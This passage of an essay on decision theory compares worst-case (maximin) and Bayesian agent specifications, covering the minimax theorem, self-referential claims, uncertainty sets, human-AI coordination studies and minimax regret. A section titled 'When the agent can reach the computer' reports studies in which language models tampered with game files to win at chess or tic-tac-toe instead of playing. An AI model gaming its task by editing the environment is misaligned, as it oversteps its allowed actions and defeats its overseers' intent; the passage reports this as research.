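A Bayesian can agree that the worst-case policy is right for some problem and still see no need for a worst-case specification. In any problem with finitely many actions and worlds, the worst-case policy is also a best response to some prior, so the designer could write that prior, tell the agent to maximise expected utility, and hope for the same behaviour. This works in the three-action table, where the safe payment is both the maximin choice and the best choice under any prior between 0.2 and 0.8. If it always worked, Dennis's two conditions could never both hold, because the prior would have the same specification error as the worst-case policy it reproduced.

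### The minimax theorem

Picture a game in which the agent picks a policy to raise its expected utility and an adversary picks the prior to lower it. Let $U(\pi,p)$ be the expected utility of policy $\pi$ under prior $p$. Whoever chooses second has the advantage of knowing the other's choice, so

$$\max_\pi\min_p U(\pi,p)\le\min_p\max_\pi U(\pi,p).$$

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two sides are equal if there are finitely many actions and worlds, the agent can randomise, and the adversary can pick any distribution over the worlds. The left side is the guaranteed value $G$. A prior that achieves the minimum on the right is called a least favourable prior, and no policy earns more than $G$ under it. The worst-case policy earns at least $G$ under every prior, so it is optimal under this one.

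Suppose a correct guess of world A pays 20, a correct guess of world B pays 10, and there is no safe payment. An agent that guesses A with probability $q$ earns $20q$ on average in world A and $10(1-q)$ in world B. Its worst-case average is highest when these are equal, at $q=1/3$, which guarantees about 6.7. If the prior gives A probability $p$, the better guess earns the larger of $20p$ and $10(1-p)$ on average. This is lowest under the least favourable prior, $p=1/3$, where it is also about 6.7. A designer who wrote even odds instead would get an agent that always guesses A, which guarantees 0 because it earns nothing in world B.

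When both guesses had a payoff of 10, the least favourable prior was one half. It moved because a payoff changed, although neither world became more or less likely. A least favourable prior depends on the agent's payoffs, so the designer can't find it by studying only the world.

Equality can fail if the agent can't randomise. If a correct guess is worth 10 in either world, the best guarantee is then 0, yet under every prior some guess has an expected payoff of at least 5. Equality can also fail with infinitely many worlds. Suppose the world is a whole number and the agent wins by naming a number at least as large. No policy guarantees a positive chance of winning, because any policy will almost always lose if the world is large enough. But under any prior the agent can name a number high enough to win with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The left side is 0 and the right side is 1, so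 no prior limits the agent to its guaranteed value.

Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues proved in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that the two sides are equal for problems with many steps when there are finitely many possible environments, states and actions, a fixed number of steps and a known reward function. The proof also requires that the agent can randomise and use what it has observed. They leave open whether equality holds for some common families of priors over infinitely many environments.

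### Wald's complete class theorem

Abraham Wald applied the same idea to statistics. He described each procedure by its risk, the expected loss it causes in each possible world. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) showed that, under what he called weak conditions, for any procedure, even one chosen without a prior, some procedure that is best under a prior has no higher risk in any world.

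When the number of worlds is finite, a geometric argument shows that a worst-case procedure exists. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, represents each procedure as a point whose coordinates are its risks in each world, then enlarges a cube from the origin until it touches the set of achievable points. Any procedure at a point of contact has the lowest possible maximum risk.

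Infinite problems need more assumptions. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) assumes that the possible distributions have densities, the loss is a convex function of the decision, and the set of decisions is compact (roughly, closed and bounded). The proof approximates the problem by a finite game. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) notes that Bayesian procedures generally no longer suffice when the set of possible worlds is not compact. Wald then had to add procedures that are Bayesian only "in the wide sense", meaning that for any margin, however small, some prior makes each one optimal to within that margin.

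For example, suppose we measure an unknown length once, the error is normally distributed, and the length could be any number. Reporting the reading unchanged has the lowest worst-case squared error. No prior makes this policy exactly optimal, because under any prior, adjusting some readings would be better, but a prior spread over a wide enough range makes it nearly optimal.

Wald also assumed a compact set of worlds when he proved that a least favourable prior exists. Lehmann (1952) showed in *On the Existence of Least Favorable Distributions* that a much weaker condition is enough when there are finitely many decisions, as in hypothesis testing.

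Chess is finite, and so is any program with limited memory and running time. The exceptions therefore do little to protect Dennis's argument. He needs to show that the prior is hard to write, or that it doesn't produce the worst-case policy.

### The work of finding the prior

In many cases, the designer would have to solve the worst-case problem to learn which prior to write. Kleine Buening and colleagues studied how worst-case priors behave when an agent has to learn by acting. They worked mainly with regret, the gap between the reward a policy gets in an environment and the most any policy could get there. If utility is used instead, an adversary free to choose any environment could pick one where every reward is zero.

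One of their problems involves several slot machines, each with an unknown chance of paying out. The agent repeatedly chooses one to play, and later rewards count for less. With two machines and each step's reward worth 0.9 times the previous step's, the worst prior they found puts slightly more weight on extreme payout rates than on middling ones, and is the same for both machines. With more machines, or when later rewards count for more, this prior shifts weight towards middling rates, so a designer who had worked out the right prior for two machines would have to work it out again for three.

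For a finite set of environments, Kleine Buening and colleagues find the worst prior by elimination. Their algorithm picks a prior near the centre of the remaining candidates, computes the best policy for it, and uses that policy's regret in each environment to rule out the priors on one side. Each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume with high probability. But with 16 environments, it takes about 85 cuts to narrow the range tenfold in every direction, and each cut requires solving a complete planning problem.

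In five randomly generated sets of 16 environments, the minimax policy had much lower worst-case regret than the best policy under a uniform prior. In a harder test with infinitely many environments and 1,000 steps, the minimax policy was the most robust of three policies across six priors, though the method used there was approximate and had no guarantees.

Finding the prior is not always hard. For a one-step problem with a finite payoff table, a single linear program gives both the worst-case policy and a least favourable prior. Sometimes symmetry gives the prior directly, as with the even odds in "guess the bit". Delatte, who studies when such priors exist, notes that computing one is often the only way to find a worst-case procedure. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Least-favourable distribution* describes looking for the procedure directly as the more usual practice. With either approach,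 whoever writes the specification can leave the prior to the solver.

Difficulty of computation also can't determine which specification is easier to write in Dennis's model, because the model ignores the computation needed to solve a specification. A designer could write "use the least favourable prior" and let the solver work out the probabilities. That is as short as any worst-case instruction, but it defines the prior through the worst-case problem. If a Bayesian specification must state the actual probabilities, the designer has to work them out first, unless symmetry or another shortcut gives them.

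### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose the designer has found the least favourable prior and written it correctly. The agent may still not play the worst-case policy.

In rock-paper-scissors, the worst-case policy plays each move a third of the time and guarantees an average score of 0. Under the least favourable prior, the opponent does the same. Every policy then averages 0, so "always rock" is a best response, even though in its worst case, against an opponent who always plays paper, it loses every round.

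No other prior helps. Any uneven prior makes some moves better than others, so the even mix is no longer a best response. A small error in the prior has the same effect. If the designer writes 34% rock, 33% paper and 33% scissors, the agent should always play paper.

The problem arises whenever the worst-case policy has to randomise. A random policy's expected reward is the average of its moves' expected rewards, so it can be a best response to a prior only if every move in the mix is equally good. Kleine Buening and colleagues likewise point out that, in learning problems, the best policy under the worst prior achieves the value of the game under that prior but need not be the minimax policy. In one of their two-environment examples, two deterministic policies were both best responses, but only a mixture of them had the same regret in both environments.

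The Bayesian could break ties between equally good policies by choosing the one with the best worst case, but that reintroduces the maximin instruction. A better repair is to include in the prior some opponents who notice patterns, so that "always rock" does badly over many rounds. But some deterministic policy is always among the best responses to a prior, so the solver might return a fixed sequence complicated enough to fool those opponents. Someone with a copy of the program could then predict the whole sequence and win every round. The repair therefore doesn't guarantee good performance against every opponent, though whether this matters depends on who will play against the agent.

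When the worst-case policy doesn't randomise, a prior may be enough to produce the same policy, as it is in the three-action table. Chess, Dennis's example, also needs no randomisation, so it needs separate discussion.

### "The opponent plays perfectly"

In chess, an obvious candidate for a short belief that yields the worst-case policy is that the opponent plays perfectly. An agent that maximises expected utility under this belief expects the most damaging reply to any move it considers, so it picks the same moves as an exact minimax search for as long as the opponent behaves as expected.

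If the opponent makes a mistake, the agent can't use Bayes' rule to update its belief, because the belief assigned that move zero probability and the rule would have to divide by zero. The original instruction doesn't determine how the agent should play after the mistake either, since positions the agent was certain it would never reach contribute nothing to its expected utility.

Suppose chess is a draw under perfect play, and a policy plays soundly until the opponent errs, then resigns. It always draws against a perfect opponent, so it is a best response to the belief that the opponent is perfect. But its worst case is a loss, since any opponent can beat it by blundering. Maximin rules this policy out because it takes the minimum over all opponents, including those that blunder.

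To fix this, suppose the agent believes that the opponent plays perfectly except for a one-in-a-million chance, on each move, of picking a legal move at random. Every position the opponent could bring about then has some probability, so Bayes' rule always applies. Even in a game of several thousand moves, the chance of any slip is below 1%. An unsound move loses at least half a point against perfect play, which is more than the agent can expect to gain from such a rare slip. The agent therefore plays soundly in every position and keeps the worst-case guarantee. Unlike maximin, this belief also gives the agent a reason to punish mistakes and to choose, among equally safe moves, the one that gives a careless opponent more ways to go wrong.

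This is a serious problem for the chess example. The repaired belief takes only a sentence to write. It is false of every human player, but acting on it does no worse than the worst-case policy wherever that policy is nearly optimal. If the designer may use this belief, then not every simple belief about a chess opponent is importantly wrong, and neither specification has a clear advantage.

Dennis could answer that "perfectly" just restates the worst-case instruction. To say which replies are perfect, the designer has to define the value of a position, and that definition alternates between the agent's best move and the opponent's most damaging one. The solver then has to do the worst-case calculation before it can assign any probabilities. On this view, the designer can specify the belief only because the worst-case specification is already available.

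Yet "the opponent plays perfectly" does describe the opponent, and it could be true or false. It is therefore a belief, though its content comes from the worst-case calculation. "The opponent is the worst one for this agent" is a different kind of statement, because whether it is true depends on the agent's own policy. A perfect player never gives away half a point, whoever it plays, while the worst opponent for a particular agent is the one that best exploits that agent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, a perfect player randomises, but the worst opponent for "always rock" always plays paper. The program that beat KataGo by building rings lost to human amateurs, so it was far from a perfect player, but it was close to the worst opponent KataGo could meet.

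### Claims about the agent's own policy

Dennis calls such statements self-referential claims and bases his answer to the objection on them. Formally, a self-referential claim is a set of pairs, each made up of a policy and a distribution over worlds for which the claim is true. "The world is one of the worst for your policy" is the set

$$F=\{(\pi,w): U(\pi,w)=\min_{w'}U(\pi,w')\}.$$

An ordinary prior can't directly represent a worst case that depends on the agent's choice, because it gives each world one probability, whatever the agent decides to do. In "guess the bit", the worst world is the one the agent doesn't guess.

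An ordinary Bayesian agent derives its beliefs about its own prospects from its beliefs about everything else. If its model of an engine implies that a repair will work, it expects to succeed. Dennis also wants the agent to reason in the other direction, so that if a designer tells it the repair won't work, it concludes that something in its model is wrong.

His other example is an agent that is overconfident about the stock market. The claim that nobody can beat the market would be false, since some traders do. It would be accurate to tell the agent that someone with its knowledge is unlikely to beat the market, but that claim refers to the agent itself.

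This kind of claim links the agent's plan to the world even when neither influences the other. Suppose two people toss coins in separate rooms. The results are independent, but once someone says that they match, you can infer either result from the other. Statisticians call an event that depends on two separate causes a collider. Whether the repair succeeds depends on both the plan and the fault, so information about success makes the two dependent.

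In the engine example, the designer tells the overconfident agent that it has at most an even chance of fixing the engine on its own. If the agent applies this only to its original plan, it drops the fuel repair and plans to clear the air intake instead. But the designer meant that the agent would be unlikely to succeed even after hearing the advice and changing its plan.

### The two readings

The claim is supposed to cover the plan the agent makes after hearing it. But the agent compares several plans before choosing one to carry out, and Dennis distinguishes two ways to apply the claim to the plans it doesn't choose.

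On the agent-referential reading, the claim applies to every policy the agent considers. The agent therefore gives each possible repair at most an even chance of working, which is too low to justify trying it, so it pays the mechanic.

On the strategy-referential reading, the claim applies only to the policy the agent actually chooses. When the agent considers switching to another policy, it keeps the beliefs about the world that fit its actual choice. The choice and the beliefs determine each other, so the agent needs a choice and beliefs that are consistent.

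The difference matters in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Dennis's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The designer tells the agent, "Your opponent will play the same strategy as you." Under the agent-referential reading, the agent compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates. Under the strategy-referential reading, the opponent's move stays fixed while the agent considers its options, so defecting always earns 1 more and the agent defects.

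Neither answer is right in every case. If the opponent is an exact copy of the agent's program, the agent can reasonably expect the opponent to switch too. If a coin toss decided the opponent's move long ago, the match is a coincidence, and switching won't change the opponent's move.

The disagreement resembles the old philosophical dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility given that the agent takes it, so it treats the action as evidence about the world. Causal decision theory considers only what the action would cause. The agent-referential reading corresponds to the evidential theory and the strategy-referential reading to the causal one. Philosophers usually illustrate the dispute with clones and perfect predictors, but Dennis shows that it can also arise from ordinary advice about a car.

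The agent-referential reading of the worst-case claim is exactly maximin, since the agent judges each policy by the world that is worst for that policy. On the strategy-referential reading, the agent needs a policy that is a best response to its belief and a belief that is as bad as possible for its policy. By the minimax theorem, such a pair consists of a maximin policy and a least favourable prior. Dennis can therefore accept that the prior exists, but the designer doesn't have to write it because the claim leaves the agent to find it.

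### When a claim has a consistent belief

Because of this circularity, there may be no belief that fits. Dennis's Theorem 4 shows that one always exists if there are finitely many actions and possible worlds and the claim meets two conditions. First, for every policy, some distribution over worlds must make the claim true, so that the agent can't refute the claim by choosing differently. "You will take action 1" fails this test, and no rational agent could believe it if action 1 were always worse than another. Second, the claim must be closed, which means that if it is true of a sequence of policies and distributions that approaches a limit, it is also true of the limit.

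The proof resembles John Nash's proof that games have equilibria. For any policy and belief, Dennis collects the beliefs that are certain of the claim about that policy, together with the policies that are best responses to that belief. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then shows that some policy and belief belong to their own collection, so the belief is certain of the claim about the policy, and the policy is a best response to the belief.

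Closedness can fail over a single point. In "guess the bit", suppose the claim is that the bit is fixed, is the worst value for the agent's policy, and is 0 whenever the two values are equally bad. Then whatever the agent plans, the claim implies that one particular guess would do better, which an agent that chooses optimally can't believe about its own choice.

Theorem 5 adds a third condition, that the claim must not "assist" a bad policy. With this condition added, the agent-referential reading leads to a policy that some strategy-referential belief also supports. The claim pairs each policy with a world. It assists a policy if that policy would earn less than another in both of their paired worlds, but looks better when the agent judges each policy in its own world. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, cooperation earns less than defection against either opponent, but it looks better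 because the claim pairs it with a cooperative opponent.

The worst-case claim meets this condition. Suppose policy $\pi$ earns less than $\pi'$ in the world that is worst for $\pi'$. In its own worst world, $\pi$ earns no more than it does there, so it can't rank above $\pi'$ when the agent judges each policy in that policy's worst world. A designer can therefore specify the worst case using the simpler agent-referential reading without first settling the philosophical dispute.

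The theorem guarantees agreement with at least one strategy-referential solution, but there may be several. Suppose a correct guess of 0 scores 2, a correct guess of 1 scores 1, and the designer says, "You are likely to guess right." Expecting 0 and guessing 0 is consistent with this statement, and so is expecting 1 and guessing 1. Under the agent-referential reading, the agent guesses 0 because that scores more, but under the strategy-referential reading it may guess either.

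### Agents that cannot adopt a consistent belief

Theorem 4 shows that a suitable belief exists, but not that a particular agent can hold it. Dennis gives two ways an agent can fail to hold it on the strategy-referential reading.

He calls the first kind of agent stubborn. In "guess the bit", the only belief that fits the worst-case claim is even odds, paired with a policy that guesses each way half the time. Given even odds, every policy is equally good, so a solver may break the tie by always guessing 0. The worst-case claim then implies that the bit is 1, so the agent should guess 1. No belief makes this agent's behaviour fit the claim. The agent that always plays rock has the same problem, because a policy can be optimal under the right belief and still not make that belief fit the claim.

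In the other case, the agent would act correctly if it held the right belief, but Bayesian updating never produces that belief. Suppose the reward is 10 for a correct guess and 6 for abstaining. (Dennis's reward for abstaining is equivalent to 1 on this scale, but the example needs more than 5.) The agent is 99% sure that the bit is 0 and assigns a 1% chance that it is random. The designer says, "If you guess, you will be wrong at least half the time." The only consistent policy is to abstain. But if the agent abstains, the claim gives it no information about the bit, so its belief doesn't change and it still prefers to guess 0.

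The engine advice has this problem too on the strategy-referential reading. If the agent pays the mechanic, it attempts no repair, so the claim is true whatever is wrong with the engine. The agent therefore remains 90% sure that there is water in the fuel, and would rather fix that. If it chooses any one repair, the claim rules out the corresponding fault, and the agent prefers a different repair. A belief that all six faults are equally likely would support paying the mechanic, but updating on the advice can't produce that belief. Dennis's example works because he uses the agent-referential reading, which needs no fixed point.

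Even true advice can leave the agent's behaviour undetermined. In another of his examples, a risky investment pays 2 in a good market and 0 in a bad one, while a safe investment always pays 1. Good and bad markets are equally likely, and the agent's prior makes the two investments equally attractive. If the designer says that the agent will take the risk and gain more often than it will play safe and avoid a loss, the agent takes the risk, which makes the statement true. If the designer says the opposite, the agent plays safe, which makes that statement true.

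Dennis presents self-referential claims partly as a way to correct an agent without lying to it. He objects to telling an investor that the market will respond adversarially, because that would be false. But "the world is one of the worst for your policy" is usually false too, since few chess players find the most damaging reply to every move and an engine fault doesn't depend on the driver's plans. A designer who gives an agent this claim has to defend it as they would a false prior, by showing that the resulting policy does well in the real problem.

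## When the worst case is a poor guide

In chess, a worst-case specification can be as short as "assume the worst opponent" because the rules fix the uncertainty set and the result of the game fixes the utility, apart from the value of a draw. Most problems have no such rules, so the designer has to decide which possibilities belong in the set and how bad each outcome is.

### Choosing the uncertainty set

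Suppose a delivery robot can cross a bridge, take a longer road or stay in its depot. A delivery is worth 10 by the bridge and 7 by the road, getting stuck at a closed route is worth −2, and staying in the depot is worth 0. Each action's worst-case value depends on which worlds are in the set.

| Worlds in the set | Bridge | Road | Stay | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | 10 | 7 | 0 | Bridge |
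| Everything open; bridge closed | −2 | 7 | 0 | Road |
| Everything open; bridge closed; both routes closed | −2 | −2 | 0 | Stay |

The narrowest set gives a guarantee of 10 that fails the first time the bridge closes. With the widest set, the robot never delivers anything. If getting stuck carried no penalty, the widest set would give every action a guaranteed value of 0, so maximin would rank them equally. The middle set looks sensible only to a designer who thinks that bridge closures are common enough to matter and total closures are not, and the worst-case specification was supposed to avoid such judgements about probability.

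A set that is too wide is easier to notice than one that is too narrow, because the designer sees a guaranteed value of 0 before deployment and knows that something has to change. If the set is too narrow, the designer sees a guaranteed value of 10 and is reassured.

"Assume the worst" is also incomplete until the designer says what to assume the worst about. A robot choosing between a bridge and a road will avoid whichever one it assumes the worst about. Designers usually take the worst case over one feature and treat the rest differently. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, but not that the eavesdropper has also stolen the key. Similarly, the worst case in Dennis's chess example covers the opponent's moves but not power cuts.

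Suppose a machine learning program has to sort new photographs into cats and dogs. Without such limits, the set contains every possible way of labelling them. The training photographs then provide no information about the new ones, so no program can guarantee better results than a coin toss.

A carefully limited set can take as much space to describe as a prior. Dennis's first condition concerns beliefs simple enough to write down, so a designer who spends a page describing the set should compare the result with priors that also take a page.

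### When the agent can reach the computer

Even chess loses its advantages if the agent can act on the computer as well as the board. In 2025, Palisade Research told language models to beat a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some models tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites the study as an example of specification gaming, in which a model scores highly by doing something nobody intended, and describes its chess setting as a toy.

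A worst-case specification would give no protection here. Perfect play from the opening position probably guarantees only a draw. Replacing the stored position with a winning one guarantees a win against every opponent, so if the written utility is 1 for any recorded win, maximin ranks tampering above perfect play. The designer could count only wins achieved by legal moves, or add worlds in which a referee cancels the game, but the rules of chess don't supply either.

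Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, told three models about a tic-tac-toe game in which every legal move loses to a competent opponent, and about the files that ran the game. Averaged over six versions of the instructions, the models said they would edit the files in 17.5% to 37.1% of runs. None did so without a system prompt. When the instructions told them never to consider a move that would lead to a loss, they chose to quit in 51% to 66% of runs. Quitting literally satisfies that instruction, much as the robot satisfies its worst-case specification by staying in the depot.

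Malmqvist recorded only what the models said they would do, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found similar behaviour in settings where models could act. Every leading model they tested exploited its instructions at least some of the time in most of their eight settings, and telling a model not to do so reduced the rate but didn't eliminate it. In four pairs of models, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks increased the rate by 32% to 170%. None of these models is a maximin agent, so the results don't favour either kind of specification. They do show how easily a written utility can differ from the intended one when the agent can take actions the designer didn't consider.

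### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known objection to maximin in 1975, in a critique of the philosopher John Rawls, who had used the rule to argue for his principles of justice. Harsanyi imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and a much better one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, someone following maximin would take the dull job, and Harsanyi wrote that by the same reasoning nobody could ever cross a street.

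Suppose the dull job is worth 0, the good job 10 and death −1,000,000, and the chance of a crash is one in ten million. The flight lowers the expected value of the good job by only 0.1, to 9.9. Maximin still chooses the dull job, and would even if the chance were a million times smaller, because the chance doesn't enter the calculation.

Rawls said he did not intend the rule for small everyday choices. He thought it suited choices in which probabilities are unavailable, the alternatives could have intolerable outcomes, and the person cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Harsanyi answered that his examples did not depend on the size of the choice. He was right about size, but the job example fails Rawls's third condition, because the person choosing cares a lot about getting the better job.

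That condition resembles Dennis's requirement that the worst-case policy be nearly optimal. Staying in New York has a specification error of 9.9, so Dennis would not recommend maximin there either. Harsanyi's example refutes maximin as a general rule of rational choice, but Dennis doesn't claim that maximin is such a rule.

A designer might leave crashes out of the set, but this again requires a judgement about probability, and the omissions can add up. If a designer leaves out 100 independent dangers because each has a one-in-a-thousand chance, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one occurs. The designer could instead replace the world where the plane certainly crashes with distributions under which the chance of a crash is capped.

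Small probabilities are less reassuring when someone is looking for the rare case. Ring positions seldom arise in ordinary Go, but KataGo's adversary steered almost every game into one. By contrast, a plane doesn't become more likely to crash because a particular passenger has boarded. Preparing for an improbable disaster, whatever must be given up to do so, therefore makes more sense when an opponent wants the disaster and can bring it about.

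### A partner instead of an opponent

Now suppose the other player is a partner who wants the agent to succeed. The agent can go left, go right or act alone, and the partner goes left or right. The agent gets 10 if they go the same way, 0 if they go different ways, and 6 if it acts alone. These are the payoffs of the three-action table with a smaller safe payoff, so if the set includes both partners who go left and partners who go right, the worst-case policy again plays safe by acting alone.

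If 95% of partners actually go left, going left earns 9.5 on average and acting alone has an error of 3.5. A designer who writes the crude belief "70% go left" gets an agent that goes left, because it expects 7 from going left and 6 from acting alone. The belief is off by 25 percentage points, but the agent's error is zero because any figure above 60% leads to the same choice. The designer must still get the direction right, since an agent that believes 70% go right would earn only 0.5.

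A partner and an opponent are likely to present the agent with different distributions of behavior. A good chess opponent looks for the agent's weaknesses. A partner who also gains from matching has a reason to do what most people do, which moves the share going left away from one half, where acting alone is best. Two maximin agents paired with each other would both act alone and get 6 each, when both could have gotten 10.

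### Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used two small game trees in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* to explain why methods that work against opponents may fail with partners. In the competitive game, the agent expects the human to make the most damaging reply, so it chooses a branch where it expects to get 3. The human makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent expects the human to help it reach 8. The human makes a mistake, and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the game.

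The second agent assumes a perfect partner, so it isn't planning for the worst case. But self-play can produce both kinds of agent. A copy that plays as an agent's opponent punishes its mistakes, while a copy that plays as its partner develops shared habits with it that a stranger doesn't know.

To test this, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a dish and deliver it for a shared reward. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people and trained a crude model to imitate the players. They then trained one agent to work with this human model and others to work with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents.

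Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot, so it waited there for a soup while its human partner filled the bottom pot.

A crude belief about the partner was not always better. A planning program that relied on the human model got stuck in loops when paired with a second model trained on different human games. The people in the study could adapt to an agent's habits, which probably helped the self-play agents. No agent in the experiment followed maximin, so the results compare two beliefs about the partner. A rough imitation of people worked better than assuming the partner is a copy of the agent.

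### Limiting the set of partners

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, which Dennis co-wrote, tested what happens when the worst case covers every possible partner. In one game, two players score by collecting coins of the same colour. They trained partners to minimise the scores of seven agents that had already been trained, and all seven agents scored zero because the partners collected no coins. An agent trained against such a partner from the start learned nothing useful, because every policy has the same guarantee when the set of possible partners includes one that sabotages the game.

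The paper's remedy is to include only rational partners, meaning those whose policy is a best response to at least one policy that the agent might play. This excludes saboteurs, because sabotage is not the best way to score with any teammate. In a small example, a saboteur can keep the agent's score at −1 whatever the agent does. With only rational partners in the set, the agent can guarantee 0.5 by tossing a coin between its two actions.

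A rational partner can still be very hard to work with. Lauffer and colleagues trained a rational partner to expose the weaknesses of a self-play agent in an *Overcooked* kitchen. The agent earned 240 points with its own copy but only 4.6 with this partner. It expected both cooks to move around each other clockwise, but the partner moved counterclockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way. Training can fix this weakness, but it can't help an agent whose partner refuses to cook.

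Human partners may not be rational in this sense. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of someone who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. An agent trained with partners who made onion soup added onions to this person's tomato soup, which made it worthless. A set limited to partners who score as many points as possible can leave such people out. *ROTATE* (2025) limits the set to competent teammates and minimises the worst regret instead of maximising the worst utility.

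The designer can also list the partners. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) first tried this on three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with nine partners. Each player got 4 per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A lone defector got 5 and the other player got 0.

| Policy | Average with the nine partners | Lowest score with any of them | Average with 512 similar partners |
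|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin over the list | 7.69 | 3.00 | 8.34 |
| Best response to equal weights | 8.54 | 2.00 | 8.07 |

One partner, who always defected, mainly shaped the maximin policy. The policy had trained so little with cooperative partners that it had not learned how to respond to them, which is a small-scale example of Harsanyi's complaint. It still did slightly better on average with the 512 new partners.

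Villin and colleagues prove that the guarantee, reduced by $\varepsilon T^2\rho/2$, extends to unlisted partners who behave similarly to listed ones. Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance to the nearest listed partner, $T$ is the number of rounds and $\rho$ is the largest payoff in a round. In this test $\varepsilon$ was 0.5, $T$ was 3 and $\rho$ was 5, so the reduction was 11.25. This was more than the original guarantee of 3, so the theorem guaranteed nothing with the new partners, though the lowest score with them was again 3.00.

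In a cooking game similar to *Overcooked*, the maximin agent's lowest score with the training partners was 225, compared with 97 for the agent trained on equal weights. Its average was also higher, at 267 compared with 210. The specification can't explain the higher average, because an exact solution for equal weights would have the highest average under equal weights. Villin and colleagues suggest that concentrating on difficult partners made learning easier. When they tested the agents with new partners trained in the same way as the old ones, the maximin agent's lowest score fell to 66. That was still above the other agent's 34, but the guarantee from training did not hold for the new partners.

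### New partners in new kitchens

Other recent work gives agents a more varied set of training partners and maximises the average score. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) generate kitchens at random, train several self-play agents in them, and keep copies from early, middle and late in training as partners of different skill. They then train a new agent with these partners across many kitchens. The agent must also predict what happens next, which requires anticipating its partner.

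They tested it with 73 people in two kitchens it had not trained in, and it scored significantly higher than five earlier methods, four of which had trained in those kitchens. In 100 other unfamiliar kitchens, the methods that train in a single kitchen failed almost completely.

This is a Bayesian specification, but the designer writes a procedure for generating kitchens and partners instead of a list of probabilities. The procedure is short, and the resulting belief is good enough for useful behaviour with strangers. This is evidence that the first condition doesn't hold in this kind of problem. Zhang and colleagues did not test a maximin agent, so their results don't show whether one would have done better.

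Training with a narrower range of partners leaves obvious gaps in what an agent can do. *PopGen* (2026) reports that a self-play agent never put an onion in a pot when its partner only fetched and served soup. When the partner only filled pots, the agent picked up about 22 dishes per game but served no soup. An agent trained by a method designed to produce more varied partners added about five onions per game with the serving partner, but still served less than one soup per game with the pot-filling partner.

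In a study of 40 participants, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that AI agents generally scored lower with humans than with other AI agents, which it attributes to differences in the participants' experience of the game. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) points out that all five original kitchens offer only onions and a single recipe, so the agent only has to work out where its partner is going, not what its partner is cooking.

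## Minimising the worst regret instead

A single world in which no policy can do well is enough to make maximin useless. The delivery robot stayed in its depot once the designer allowed for both routes being closed, and an agent that trained against a saboteur learned nothing because every policy scored zero. Low payoffs in such worlds don't show that a policy is bad, so a designer can instead compare each policy with the best that any policy could have done in the same world.

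### Regret

The shortfall from that best result is the policy's regret:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}U(\pi',\theta)-U(\pi,\theta).$$

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest, a rule now known as minimax regret:

$$\min_\pi\max_\theta \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\theta).$$

To minimise the worst regret, the designer specifies the same things as for maximin, but the solver also has to work out the best achievable payoff in each world. Dennis interprets this instruction, too, as a self-referential claim that the agent's policy is likely to incur a high loss.

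Suppose the three-action table gains a third world, C, in which every action pays 0.

| | World A | World B | World C | Guaranteed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 (guess A) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Action 2 (guess B) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Action 3 (safe) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Even mix of actions 1 and 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every action now guarantees 0, so maximin ranks them equally. Minimax regret still selects action 3, because the agent's choice makes no difference in world C and so the regret there is 0. Minimax regret also sends the delivery robot out of its depot, by the road. With all three worlds in the set, the largest regret is 3 for the road, 9 for the bridge and 10 for staying put.

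Minimax regret also gives the designer a bound on specification error. The best policy for the true distribution can't earn more than an imaginary policy that knew which world it was in, so if every possible world is on the list,

$$SE(\pi)\le\sum_\theta w_T(\theta)\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\theta)\le\max_\theta\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\theta).$$

This bound can be much tighter than the one based on the guaranteed value. In an earlier example, adding a third world where the safe payment was only 2 meant the designer could rule out only errors above 6. The safe payment is still the best action in that world, so it has no regret there. Its largest regret in any world is therefore 2, and the error is at most 2 whatever the true distribution is.

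It can also be unfair to compare a policy with one that knows which world it is in. Without the safe payment, tossing a coin has a maximum regret of 5, even though no policy without that knowledge does better at even odds.

### Two weaknesses of the rule

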